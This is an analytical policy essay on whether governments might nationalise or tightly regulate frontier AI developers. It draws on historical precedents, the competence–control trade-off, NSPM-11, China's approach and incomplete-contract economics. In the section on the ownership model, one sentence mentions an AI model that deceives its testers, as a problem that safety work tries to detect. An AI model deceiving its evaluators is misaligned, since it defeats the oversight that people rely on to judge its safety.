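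The purchase price was a small part of the total cost. Bdaily's *Engineer forges ahead with billion-pound boost* (2025) reports that the investment plan had grown from £900 million to £1.3 billion. A defence minister's parliamentary answer, *Sheffield Forgemasters* (Coaker, 2026), puts the amount invested by March 2026 at £542 million, more than 200 times what the ministry had paid for the shares. The UK Metals Council's *Sheffield Forgemasters reports financial improvement for 2025* (2025) gives the company's revenue as £114.4 million and its pre-tax profit as £0.5 million in the year to March 2025. A private owner would be unlikely to put £1.3 billion into a business that earns so little, and five years after the purchase a sale looks distant.

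State ownership has not driven away Sheffield Forgemasters' civilian customers. In *Change of ownership* (2021), the company promised to keep serving nuclear power, oil and gas, and renewable energy companies. But these customers could not have paid for the new forge that the submarine programme needs.

The UK Ministry of Defence bought the Newton Aycliffe semiconductor factory, which had up to 100 skilled jobs, on 27 September 2024, after the plant had lost civilian business. Silicon UK's *Government Nationalises One Of UK's Last Semiconductor Factories* reports that the plant was at risk after Apple, a large customer, stopped buying from it. Defence Secretary John Healey told Parliament that its American owner wanted to sell the site or close it. The Independent's *Defence chiefs acquire chips factory after closure fears* adds that the factory was thought to have no outstanding orders from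 Leonardo, a big defence contractor, but that future programmes might need it. The ministry bought the plant to keep it available for that possible need, whereas a private investor would have had to keep it open for years on the chance of a military order.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Military use | Civilian market | Who had the expertise | What the state did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
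| Atomic energy | The most powerful weapon | None at first | Universities and industrial contractors | Built and owned the plants | Private reactors from 1954, public weapons |
| Radio | Directing the fleet | Ship and overseas messages, then broadcasting | Companies and the Navy | Took control of stations and bought many | Private from 1920 |
| Railways | Moving troops and supplies | Almost the whole economy | Railway companies | Rented and ran them | Private from 1920 |
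| Chips | Missile guidance | None in 1962, 90% of sales by 1978 | Private firms | Bought the early output | Private throughout |
| British suppliers | Submarine parts, fighter-jet chips | Too small to sustain the plants | The firms' own staff | Bought the firms | Forgemasters still public in 2026 |

State ownership lasted where an industry existed mainly to supply the armed forces and private investors would not fund what the forces needed. Where civilians were the main customers, it ended quickly or never began. Three things may explain the difference. Civilian sales attract private money, so the state has less need to spend its own. They also create owners and customers who want the industry in private hands, as the Navy found when it faced Marconi and the engineers. And a government that runs a civilian service gets blamed when prices rise.

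The chip industry complicates the rule. Its civilian market in 1962 was as small as that of atomic energy in 1946, since the government was buying every chip, but the expected markets differed. Texas Instruments had built a demonstration computer to show what chips could do, and it invested because it thought businesses would buy chips after the missile makers did. Some people expected great things of atomic power in 1946 too, and Congress still kept the industry in government hands. Chips, unlike atomic energy, could not destroy a city if mishandled, so danger explains at least part of what civilian demand seems to explain.

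A second pattern fits all five cases better, which is that the state took control but left the work to people who already knew how to do it. DuPont ran Hanford, railway managers ran the trains, and the forge and the factory kept their workers. The scientists' defeat of the May–Johnson bill also suggests that experts can influence the terms of state control when the state still needs them.

### How much weight can five cases bear?

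These five cases support only weak conclusions. Four are American, and American politics has been unusually hostile to public ownership. Britain ran almost all its telephones as a state monopoly from 1912 until the 1980s, by which time nearly every household wanted one. It also nationalised the aircraft-engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, after the cost of developing an airliner engine had bankrupted the company, and kept it for 16 years. Britain thus kept both in public ownership for years despite their large civilian markets.

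There are American exceptions as well. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) lists the Alaska Railroad, which the federal government built and ran until 1985, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity supplier the government has owned since 1933. Private capital had not provided either service. These examples suggest a narrower rule, that public ownership in the United States rarely lasts where private companies are willing and able to do the job.

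The timing also makes it hard to tell whether civilian demand ended state control. The government took over radio and the railways because of a war, using wartime legal powers, so both might have gone back to their owners in 1920 even with few civilian customers. The Republican victory of 1918 also helped to defeat the Navy's bill, and five cases are far too few to separate the effects of the election, the armistice and civilian demand.

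Who owns an industry may matter less than it seems from cases chosen because ownership was in dispute. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, instead studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. As each technology matured, the state tried to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge to foreign adversaries. Leung expected state control of AI to grow in the same way, through tools such as export controls, and predicted that AI companies would come under more pressure to serve national defence. Both predictions had come true by the summer of 2026.

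### Where AI has no precedent

Frontier AI looks more like the railways than the atomic bomb in its civilian demand, since more than a billion people now use it. If the pattern holds, an American government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would come under heavy pressure to give the company back, or would keep only the military part, roughly as Congress did with atomic energy in 1954.

But the 1954 division relied on a physical difference. American power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%, so inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment. AI has no such boundary, because the skill that lets a model repair a company's software also lets it find a way into an enemy's network. The 1946 act also let the commission lend researchers amounts of material too small for a bomb. A developer can limit what users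 ask of a model, but anyone given a copy of the weights has the whole model.

AI is also easier to copy than the technologies in most of the other cases. Rivals could not steal a railway, and to copy a chip they needed the maker's help or years of practice. Cryptography, which Leung studied, is a closer match because anyone can reproduce a published method.

The railway takeover seems to be the cheapest precedent because the government rented the railways instead of buying them, but its rent formula would be hard to apply to AI companies. Average income over the previous three years was a fair rent for a mature railway, but OpenAI is still losing money, so the same formula would give its shareholders nothing. They would go to court, and the government would have to argue about the market price after all.

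Leung also points out that global companies with private money now lead research that governments once paid for. A physicist who wanted to work on a reactor in 1942 needed the state's money, but to hire AI researchers today the state would have to outbid those companies. None of the five technologies changed as fast as AI, either. Locomotives changed little in the 26 months that the government held the railways, while AI models went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one in about eight months. A law that fixed the terms of a takeover could be out of date before the government took control.

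## How does military importance change the choice?

An army's greater dependence on AI may not make the state more likely to take over the companies that make it. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, political scientists Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that a government under military pressure needs private experts' skill as well as control over AI companies, and that tighter control can damage that skill. When technology is advancing fast and rivalry with another power is intense, they expect the government to regulate the companies strictly but leave them in private hands.

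### The trade-off and the four modes of control

A government wants reliable access to military technology and wants to keep that technology from rivals. Private companies may put too little effort into what the armed forces need, which Johansen and Kruck call shirking. They may also develop or use technology in ways the government does not want, such as letting it reach a hostile state, which is known as slippage. Strict supervision reduces both risks, but it also takes away some of the independence that makes the experts good at their work. An incompetent company is easier to control but of little use to the government. No government can maximise both competence and control, so it has to choose how much of each to give up.

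Johansen and Kruck sort the choices into four modes by whether a government relies on rules for private companies or on its own capacity, and whether it commands or cooperates.

| | Command | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies | *Hard regulation*: binding duties, monitoring and penalties | *Soft regulation*: voluntary codes, flexible contracts, no enforcement |
| The state's own capacity | *Centralised capacity-building*: the state develops the skills itself, so that it can do without the companies | *Collaborative capacity-building*: the state and the companies pool their skills, and both gain by continuing |

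"Regulation" here includes contracts. A clause in a Pentagon contract counts as hard regulation if it sets a precise duty and a penalty, even if Congress has passed no law.

Nationalisation comes closest to centralised capacity-building, but matches it only loosely. Johansen and Kruck have in mind a state that builds up its own research agencies until it no longer needs the companies. A state that bought OpenAI would get the experts all at once but still depend on them. Part-ownership, such as the US government's stake in Intel, has no obvious place in the table.

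### Why rivalry alone points to takeover, and rivalry with fast change does not

Which mode a government picks depends on technological change and geopolitical competition. When technology advances quickly and through breakthroughs, officials know less and less compared with the companies, so they tend to leave them alone. When a rival's armed forces are catching up and leaders believe the rival wants to overturn the existing order, military innovation becomes a national priority. The government then spends heavily on its own capacity and has less patience with companies that follow their own interests.

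| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Predicted mode | When the United States was in this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Early 2020s |

If a rival is catching up but the technology is changing slowly, the state can hope to learn the work and do it without the companies. If the technology is instead changing fast, the state would fall behind without them but is too worried to leave them unsupervised, so it keeps using them under strict rules. On this theory, a slowdown in AI progress would make a takeover more likely if the rivalry with China stayed as intense.

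Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, forecasts a national project because he expects the speed of AI progress to force the government to act. He expects researchers to keep working in a merged national effort after a takeover, while Johansen and Kruck assume that researchers' skill suffers as control tightens. That assumption would be weaker if AI systems came to do most of the research.

### Thirty years of autonomous weapons policy

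Johansen and Kruck tested the theory on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets. They used *process tracing*, a method that follows a series of decisions through official documents and looks for signs that the suspected cause produced each one. They measured technological change by patents, the computing power used in training and expert reports, and competition by military spending and US government statements about China. They would have rejected the theory if the modes of control had not changed along with the two pressures.

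In the 1990s the United States outspent China on defence by about 13 to 1, and AI research was only starting to recover from a slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked alongside universities and companies, with mixed results. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 without producing the artificial general intelligence it had aimed for, and the military abandoned a cheap missile that was supposed to circle an area and find its own targets.

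Technology advanced faster in the next decade. The yearly number of AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, and the American drone fleet grew fortyfold from 2002 to 2010. The US government still saw China mainly as an economic competitor, so it encouraged private companies and asked little of them. DARPA ran prize competitions for driverless vehicles, and companies wrote their own AI principles. The armed forces then found it hard to turn private skill into weapons. The Army gave Boeing a role much like a partner's in Future Combat Systems, a plan to network crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Officials struggled to supervise the company, and the programme was cancelled.

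By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much on defence as China, down from about seven times in 2010, and officials talked of avoiding another "Sputnik moment". The Pentagon now tried to build up its own skills. Its internal research agencies got most of the new money, and in 2018 it set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work. It struggled to hire because companies were better at attracting talent. The Navy had planned a combat drone for its aircraft carriers, changed the requirements several times and ended up with a drone that refuels other aircraft.

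In the early 2020s both pressures were strong. AI patents rose 62.7% between 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 industry produced more than 70% of foundation models. The government spent more on private AI contractors and tightened its rules. It banned exports of advanced AI chips to China, stopped agencies from buying Chinese drones and drew up a list of approved models for the armed forces.

Johansen and Kruck consider three other explanations for these shifts. The first is that institutions change easily in a young field. They accept this, but it does not explain why reforms kept reversing direction after each approach disappointed. The second is party politics, but the shifts fit poorly with changes of party. Light regulation began under the Republican George W. Bush and continued under the Democrat Barack Obama, while the Pentagon's in-house effort began in Obama's second term and peaked under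 Donald Trump. The third is business lobbying, but American firms stayed ahead of their Chinese competitors throughout, so they had little need of rescue, and the chip export ban cost some of them sales.

The replies to the second and third explanations are convincing, but the evidence for the study's own explanation is weaker. The study has only one period for each combination of pressures, and the same two researchers judged both the pressures and the responses. All four cases fit the predictions, but this could be because the proposed cause is real or because the researchers were generous in how they classified the cases.

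Johansen and Kruck's label for the late 2010s looks particularly doubtful. They describe technological change in those years as moderate, citing a plateau in patents. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and a year later Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also cite a 3.4-month doubling time for training compute as evidence of the boom in the early 2020s, but that figure comes from an OpenAI analysis of the years 2012 to 2018. If change was fast in the late 2010s, the United States faced both pressures at once and responded by building its own capacity. That would count against the theory in the same situation the country is in now. Johansen and Kruck could answer that officials' perceptions matter too, and that officials at the time were talking more about China than about breakthroughs.

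It is also unclear how strict the rules of the early 2020s were. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012. Officials rewrote it in 2023, and Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to help bring such weapons into service. The directive mainly binds the government, not private firms, so it is weak evidence about control over private experts. The chip export ban is better evidence because it imposed a binding and costly rule on American companies.

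### Does 2026 fit the theory?

The study appeared in October 2025, so its theory could not have been fitted to the events of 2026. AI's rapid gains in hacking and the alarm in Washington and Beijing showed that both pressures were strong that year. The theory therefore predicts hard regulation.

The most useful test is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It orders defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they rely on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. This meets Johansen and Kruck's definition of hard regulation because it is a binding duty with a penalty.

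The memorandum also shows why the government stopped there. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them build their own only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Agency heads can also exempt a banned company for up to a year if national security requires it. This waiver illustrates the trade-off, because it lets an agency keep a supplier that has broken the rules when it cannot do without that supplier's skill.

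In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives an explanation close to the theory. He says the government depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so it uses contracts to gain leverage and several suppliers to prevent any one from becoming a choke point. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, raises the other side of the trade-off, asking how the United States will benefit if its dispute with Anthropic deprives it of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

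The memorandum also calls for secure government computing centres and a military test range for AI, which would add to the state's own capacity. It offers willing companies help with vetting staff, protecting data centres and detecting spies, which is collaboration. Johansen and Kruck allow for such mixtures and ask only which mode prevails. Contract rules seem to prevail here, because the government needs them to get the models it would run in its own centres.

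Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum tightened anything. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive move from cautious governance to fast adoption, whereas Horowitz finds more continuity than change. Separating control over suppliers from caution about weapons resolves some of this disagreement. The memorandum sets strict limits on what a company may do to a system the armed forces use, but looser ones on how quickly the armed forces adopt such systems. The theory treats both as "control", although a government can want a lot of control over its suppliers and little caution about weapons.

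Policy on civilian releases was much softer at the start of the year. The voluntary access scheme in the June executive order was close to soft regulation. The Fable 5 shutdown and the White House's year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors were much harder. Policy therefore moved in the direction the theory predicts, but through improvised orders and private pressure rather than the settled monitoring and enforcement procedures it describes.

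#### A new command for drones

The Pentagon is also centralising, which may at first seem to support the rival prediction that the state will build its own capacity. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put unmanned systems under a single manager who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology.

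The Autonomous Warfare Command is to start work by 1 October 2027, under a four-star officer with some of the powers of a separate military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command needs authority from Congress, but that officials say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Its approved mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build cheap drones quickly. The plan brings together the military's scattered buyers and users but leaves the manufacturers in private hands. Buying more drones from these companies makes them harder to do without, whereas centralised capacity-building, in Johansen and Kruck's terms, would make them dispensable.

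Congress is working on stricter rules for the weapons themselves. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop an autonomous weapon, and records of how it chose its targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If that left hardly anyone to enforce the rules, they would have little effect in practice.

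These rules may soon matter more to AI companies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. NSPM-11 ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. If the Pentagon adopted the wider definition, the review process for missiles and drones could extend to a language model that helps choose targets.

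Events in 2026 support the theory reasonably well. The government tightened its control over AI companies but didn't take any of them over. However, almost anything between voluntary codes and state laboratories could count as hard regulation. A serious military failure that the armed forces blamed on a private developer would be a much tougher test. The theory implies that the government would still respond with stricter rules, without changing the company's ownership.

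### Four triggers for harder control

Writing in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo names four triggers, any of which could move Washington to operational integration, the last of his three stages of government control, or beyond it. All four have partly occurred or come close to occurring.

| Trigger | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model that finds unknown software flaws, makes biological weapons much easier to develop or pursues long research projects alone | Largely met for hacking |
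| Loss of visibility | Officials learn too late about a big training run, jump in ability or release, or cannot test it themselves | A minor case with Fable 5 |
| Military dependence | Frontier models become central to hacking, targeting, logistics or warning of attack | Well advanced in intelligence work, less clear elsewhere |
| Geopolitical shock | A Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole through computers abroad, or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its forces | Warning signs, no shock |

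The *capability threshold* is the clearest trigger. Triolo thinks it is strongest when the developer admits that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. He calls Mythos an early version of this trigger, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since gone further. But Anthropic released a safeguarded version of a similar model within about two months, which weakened the case that such models are too dangerous for a private company to sell.

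*Loss of visibility* has hardly occurred, since officials have not publicly complained of discovering a major training run too late. The nearest case is Fable 5, where the government acted on a weakness that Amazon's researchers found after the release. Early access to new models should make a similar case less likely, as long as companies keep granting it.

*Military dependence* has probably advanced furthest. The NSA has used Mythos, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon has deployed AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. Triolo expects a state in this position to demand assured access and the power to override the developer. NSPM-11 contains much the same demands, but Triolo was writing after Trump signed it, so the match does not count as a successful forecast.

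Military dependence on a company can also protect it from nationalisation. If the armed forces rely on a model that improves every few months, a seizure that drove out the researchers would hurt the armed forces first. They therefore have good reason to prefer guaranteed access to ownership.

Contracts would be less effective at containing a *geopolitical shock*. The narrow American lead over Chinese open models and the diversion of Nvidia chips to China have not caused the kind of alarm Triolo has in mind. He thinks formal nationalisation would become a serious option only after a crisis, or after the lighter stages had failed. Some lawmakers are already preparing for that possibility. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and Triolo treats this as contingency planning.

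Each new intervention also damages trust in American models abroad. Triolo argues that foreign governments and businesses will see that Washington can restrict an American model without warning, and that free Chinese models will look more dependable.

### Why China steers its AI companies without seizing them

China has left its leading AI laboratories as companies, many of them private, even though the Communist Party calls AI a national priority, faces the same rivalry and has far fewer legal obstacles to nationalising them. This suggests that military importance and state power are not enough to produce nationalisation.

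Triolo argues that Beijing already gets most of what it wants by steering companies. Its tools include model registration, the allocation of scarce computing power, cybersecurity reviews and informal instructions to companies. State-owned enterprises are large customers, and the agency that oversees them has pushed them to build more computing capacity and support shared open-source projects. China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases and leasing of computing power, official testing of models and national monitoring of AI. Triolo compares the state to an exoskeleton around companies that still do their own work.

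Triolo also thinks a takeover would destroy the conditions Beijing needs for progress in AI. Chinese AI depends on young engineers, start-up rewards, open research and fierce competition between cities. The government has promised in official documents to improve pay, make it easier to move between companies and institutes, and support private business, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. Triolo takes these promises as a sign that leaders know they cannot make a laboratory reach the frontier by ordering it to.

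Johansen and Kruck expect China to face the same trade-off between competence and control, although they did not study China. One episode suggests they are right. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Repeated technical failures delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. The officials' steering hurt DeepSeek's performance even though the company stayed private.

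Triolo's weakest claim is that there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. The state arms maker Norinco has also shown a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's model.

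This evidence weakens the claim but does not refute it. The accusations come from a rival government that has published little proof. DeepSeek also gives its models away, so Norinco could have used one without the company's help. An army that can download a good model has less need to own the developer or even sign a contract with it, which may be another reason Beijing has not seized an AI developer. The question is hard to settle because a Chinese company that worked closely with the military would have good reason to hide it.

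Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- an indispensable company resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses
- a model causes a serious security, biological or political incident
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on companies with different priorities
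- Chinese developers escape control by using computers or capital abroad

Even then he expects tighter licensing, Party officials inside the company and compulsory government access to come before any change of ownership.

The fourth condition links the two countries, because each government could tighten control over its AI industry after overestimating how much control the other has taken. According to Triolo, Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private principles limit state power. American analysts often assume that China has effectively nationalised its laboratories.

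### Predicting more control is different from recommending it

Johansen and Kruck explain what governments tend to do, not what they should do, so their theory doesn't endorse hard regulation. They also doubt that hard regulation will last any longer than earlier approaches, because in their account every approach disappoints somebody and leads to another reform.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" cannot be left in charge of it because people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both government ownership and central management of AI. Both positions concern what the government should do. They do not follow from a forecast of what it will do, and whether Washington ever seizes a developer would not show who is right.

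Ackerman's argument is strong where one executive could decide whether to sell a dangerous capability. Johansen and Kruck share some of this concern, warning that reliance on private experts gives unelected people power over the use of force. But Ackerman's premise supports public control of weapons, and most of what an AI company sells is not a weapon. Public control also means control by particular officials. In August, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's leaders had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. Under public ownership, they could have changed the company's policy without a court's permission.

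The forecast matters to the recommendation in one respect, because Johansen and Kruck warn that a bigger role for the security state could militarise the industry. Governments value AI companies partly because, unlike traditional defence contractors, they don't innovate for a single customer. A company that came to serve only the state might lose that advantage. Supporters of a takeover have to show either that this would not happen or that the added control is worth the loss.

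Military importance also does not determine who should set the limits on how AI is used. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from switching off a system in the field, but does not settle whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits on domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz approves of making commanders answerable for how they use AI, but points out that this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect checks on their own power. When the military needs AI more, both the companies' refusals and the government's mistakes have more serious consequences.

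## Does public ownership work better when safety cannot be written into a contract?

No contract or law can list everything an AI company must do to keep its models safe. A rule can require a test before release, but it can't specify how hard the testers should try, and new dangers may appear before officials have written rules for them. The owner normally decides whatever the rules leave open. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) worked out when the state should be that owner. They had prisons in mind, but their model suits any service whose quality is hard to put in writing. It also covers regulated companies, because the paper treats a regulatory policy as an incomplete contract between the government and a private firm.

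### How the model works

A government contracts with the manager of a facility to provide a basic version of a service at a set price. The manager can then put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality, neither of which the contract mentions. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Improving quality is worth β(i) after its costs.

For AI, quality can stand for safety and security. A developer might cut costs by shortening its tests or having fewer people guard the model weights. It might improve quality by finding a better way to detect a model that deceives its testers.

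Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court. When a change needs the other side's consent, they bargain and split the gain equally. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit, so society does best when a little more effort of either kind would bring a net gain of exactly one per unit. The prime marks below stand for that extra gain:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

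A *private owner* can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm. But the government will pay for better quality only if it agrees to a new price, and the bargaining leaves the owner with half the gain. The owner therefore chooses:

c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

The harm b(e) has dropped out, so a private owner cuts costs too hard. It also does too little to improve quality.

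A *public manager* needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the government can refuse a harmful cut. However, the government can also keep part of the manager's idea and hire someone else to carry it out. The model uses λ for the share of the gain that would disappear with the manager. The two sides bargain only over that share, and the manager gets half of it:

(λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1

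A public manager takes the harm into account but has little reason to try anything new.

### A worked example

Suppose that the cost savings are c = 4√e, the quality improvement is β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. A private owner chooses e = 4 and i = 1, however much harm the cuts do. This saves 8 and improves quality by 4, for 5 units of effort. If the harm is b = 2√e = 4, the total surplus is 8 + 4 − 4 − 5 = 3. If the harm is b = 3.5√e = 7, the surplus falls to zero.

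| Harm from cost-cutting | Owner | Effort on costs (e) | Effort on quality (i) | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2√e | Public | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 3.5√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5√e | Public | 0.004 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

With these numbers, private ownership is better until cost-cutting destroys about 63% as much value as it saves. The public surplus hardly changes between the two cases because public managers cut costs so little.

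The result also depends heavily on λ. If nobody could replace the manager (λ = 1), public ownership would do better in both cases, by 3.75 to 3 and by about 3 to 0. Public ownership improves because the manager then receives half the value of each new idea. Leading AI researchers are also hard to replace, but a state laboratory is unlikely to see the same gain, because federal pay limits would probably stop the government from giving them that share.

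### Is frontier AI more like a weapon or an army?

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because innovation in weapons design is very valuable and because the government can limit the damage from cost-cutting by setting performance requirements and testing whether weapons meet them.

"The Proper Scope of Government" argues against privatising the armed forces. A private company that owned nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency, or threaten to use them, until the government paid. A general might try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas with a company it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. The paper also argues for keeping foreign policy in public hands, because governments change their minds often and a contractor could charge for every change.

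Frontier AI has something in common with all three. Innovation is very fast, which favours private ownership. The armed forces can test whether a model finds flaws in a network, much as they would test a missile, but they can't test nearly as well how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried, or how careful the developer's staff are with its weights. When the Pentagon changed its mind about the terms it wanted from Anthropic, it had to bargain with an owner who could refuse, as in the foreign-policy example.

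Competition can make private companies more careful. Hart and colleagues note that if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a company that cuts corners loses sales. Businesses can judge how well a model writes software, but they can't judge how easily a spy could steal it. Many of the people a stolen model harms would also never have been customers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little sign that developers neglect everyday product failures, but gives several reasons why they might neglect catastrophes. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research is expensive upfront and also benefits competitors. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also predicts that developers will spend too little on safety without regulation.

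*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more mixed result, using a mathematical model of one AI developer that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. The model covers problems such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

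AI also departs from two assumptions in the 1997 model. One is that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though Hart and colleagues accept that it can. An extreme example would be a developer that saved a few million dollars on security and then lost a model capable of attacking power grids. The possibility of such harm strengthens the case for an owner who cares about it.

They also assume that the government can see the harm, even if it cannot prove it in court. That assumption is doubtful for AI, which weakens the case for public ownership. A public owner can refuse a dangerous shortcut only if someone recognises the danger. If the tests are unreliable, an official who approves a release may know no more about the risk than a chief executive would.

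The model therefore supports different owners for different parts of the work. Developing and improving AI models looks more like making weapons, where private companies have the advantage. Guarding the few most dangerous AI models and deciding who may use them looks more like running an army, where the state has the advantage.

### Are private companies more efficient?

Economists have much better evidence on cost and profit than on safety. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reviewed the research on privatisation and concluded that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. One of the stronger studies it discusses followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. That study estimated that switching from full state ownership to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6% to 2% a year in the long run, and that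 a partial switch would have little effect.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because governments don't choose at random which firms to own or sell. They tend to pick their more profitable companies for public share sales, which can make privatisation look more successful than it is. Megginson and Netter also found little evidence on how privatisation affects consumers.

During the Second World War, the US government carried out something close to an experiment in nationalisation when it took over German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 American companies. It held between 35% and 100% of each company's shares, in some cases for more than 20 years. The companies performed about as well as private ones, although researchers found suitable comparisons for only five of them. The government was a passive investor in competitive industries and later sold its shares, which is very different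 from seizing an AI developer to change what it does.

Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues later reviewed the evidence from formerly communist countries, with more attention to cause and effect. Private ownership alone was not enough to make a firm efficient. Firms generally improved when foreign investors bought them, but sales to domestic owners often brought smaller gains, or none in much of the former Soviet Union.

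### Is safety worse under private ownership?

In the 1990s private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mainly because they paid their guards less. Hart and colleagues cite a Tennessee report of 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at a private prison over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three prisons and they may have recorded injuries differently.

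The main accreditation body for those prisons had 463 standards, but they mostly required a prison to have written policies and seldom specified what the policies should contain. A law that makes AI developers publish safety plans can have the same weakness.

Ambulances in Stockholm offer a much better test of the model. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same small area. Dispatchers chose ambulances by distance and availability, regardless of who owned them, so chance largely decided which of these patients got a private crew.

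The private companies did better on what their contracts measured, responding to calls 8% faster and reaching patients 7% faster. But their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, or about 420 additional deaths for each year of service. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home. The companies seem to have saved money through longer shifts, more temporary staff and less training. The lost years of life were worth considerably more than outsourcing saved.

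Hart and colleagues predicted this pattern, and it suggests that an AI developer could pass every required test while neglecting whatever the tests left out. But the pattern does not appear in every service. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a German study in which for-profit hospitals did no worse than public ones for common diagnoses. They also cite *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), which found lower mortality under private provision in Swedish elderly care between 1990 and 2009. The difference may be that families can choose a nursing home but not an ambulance.

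#### Nuclear plants, water and clean air

Nuclear power is closer to AI because an accident can harm people far from the plant. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. A shorter account, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that has to shut down has no electricity to sell.

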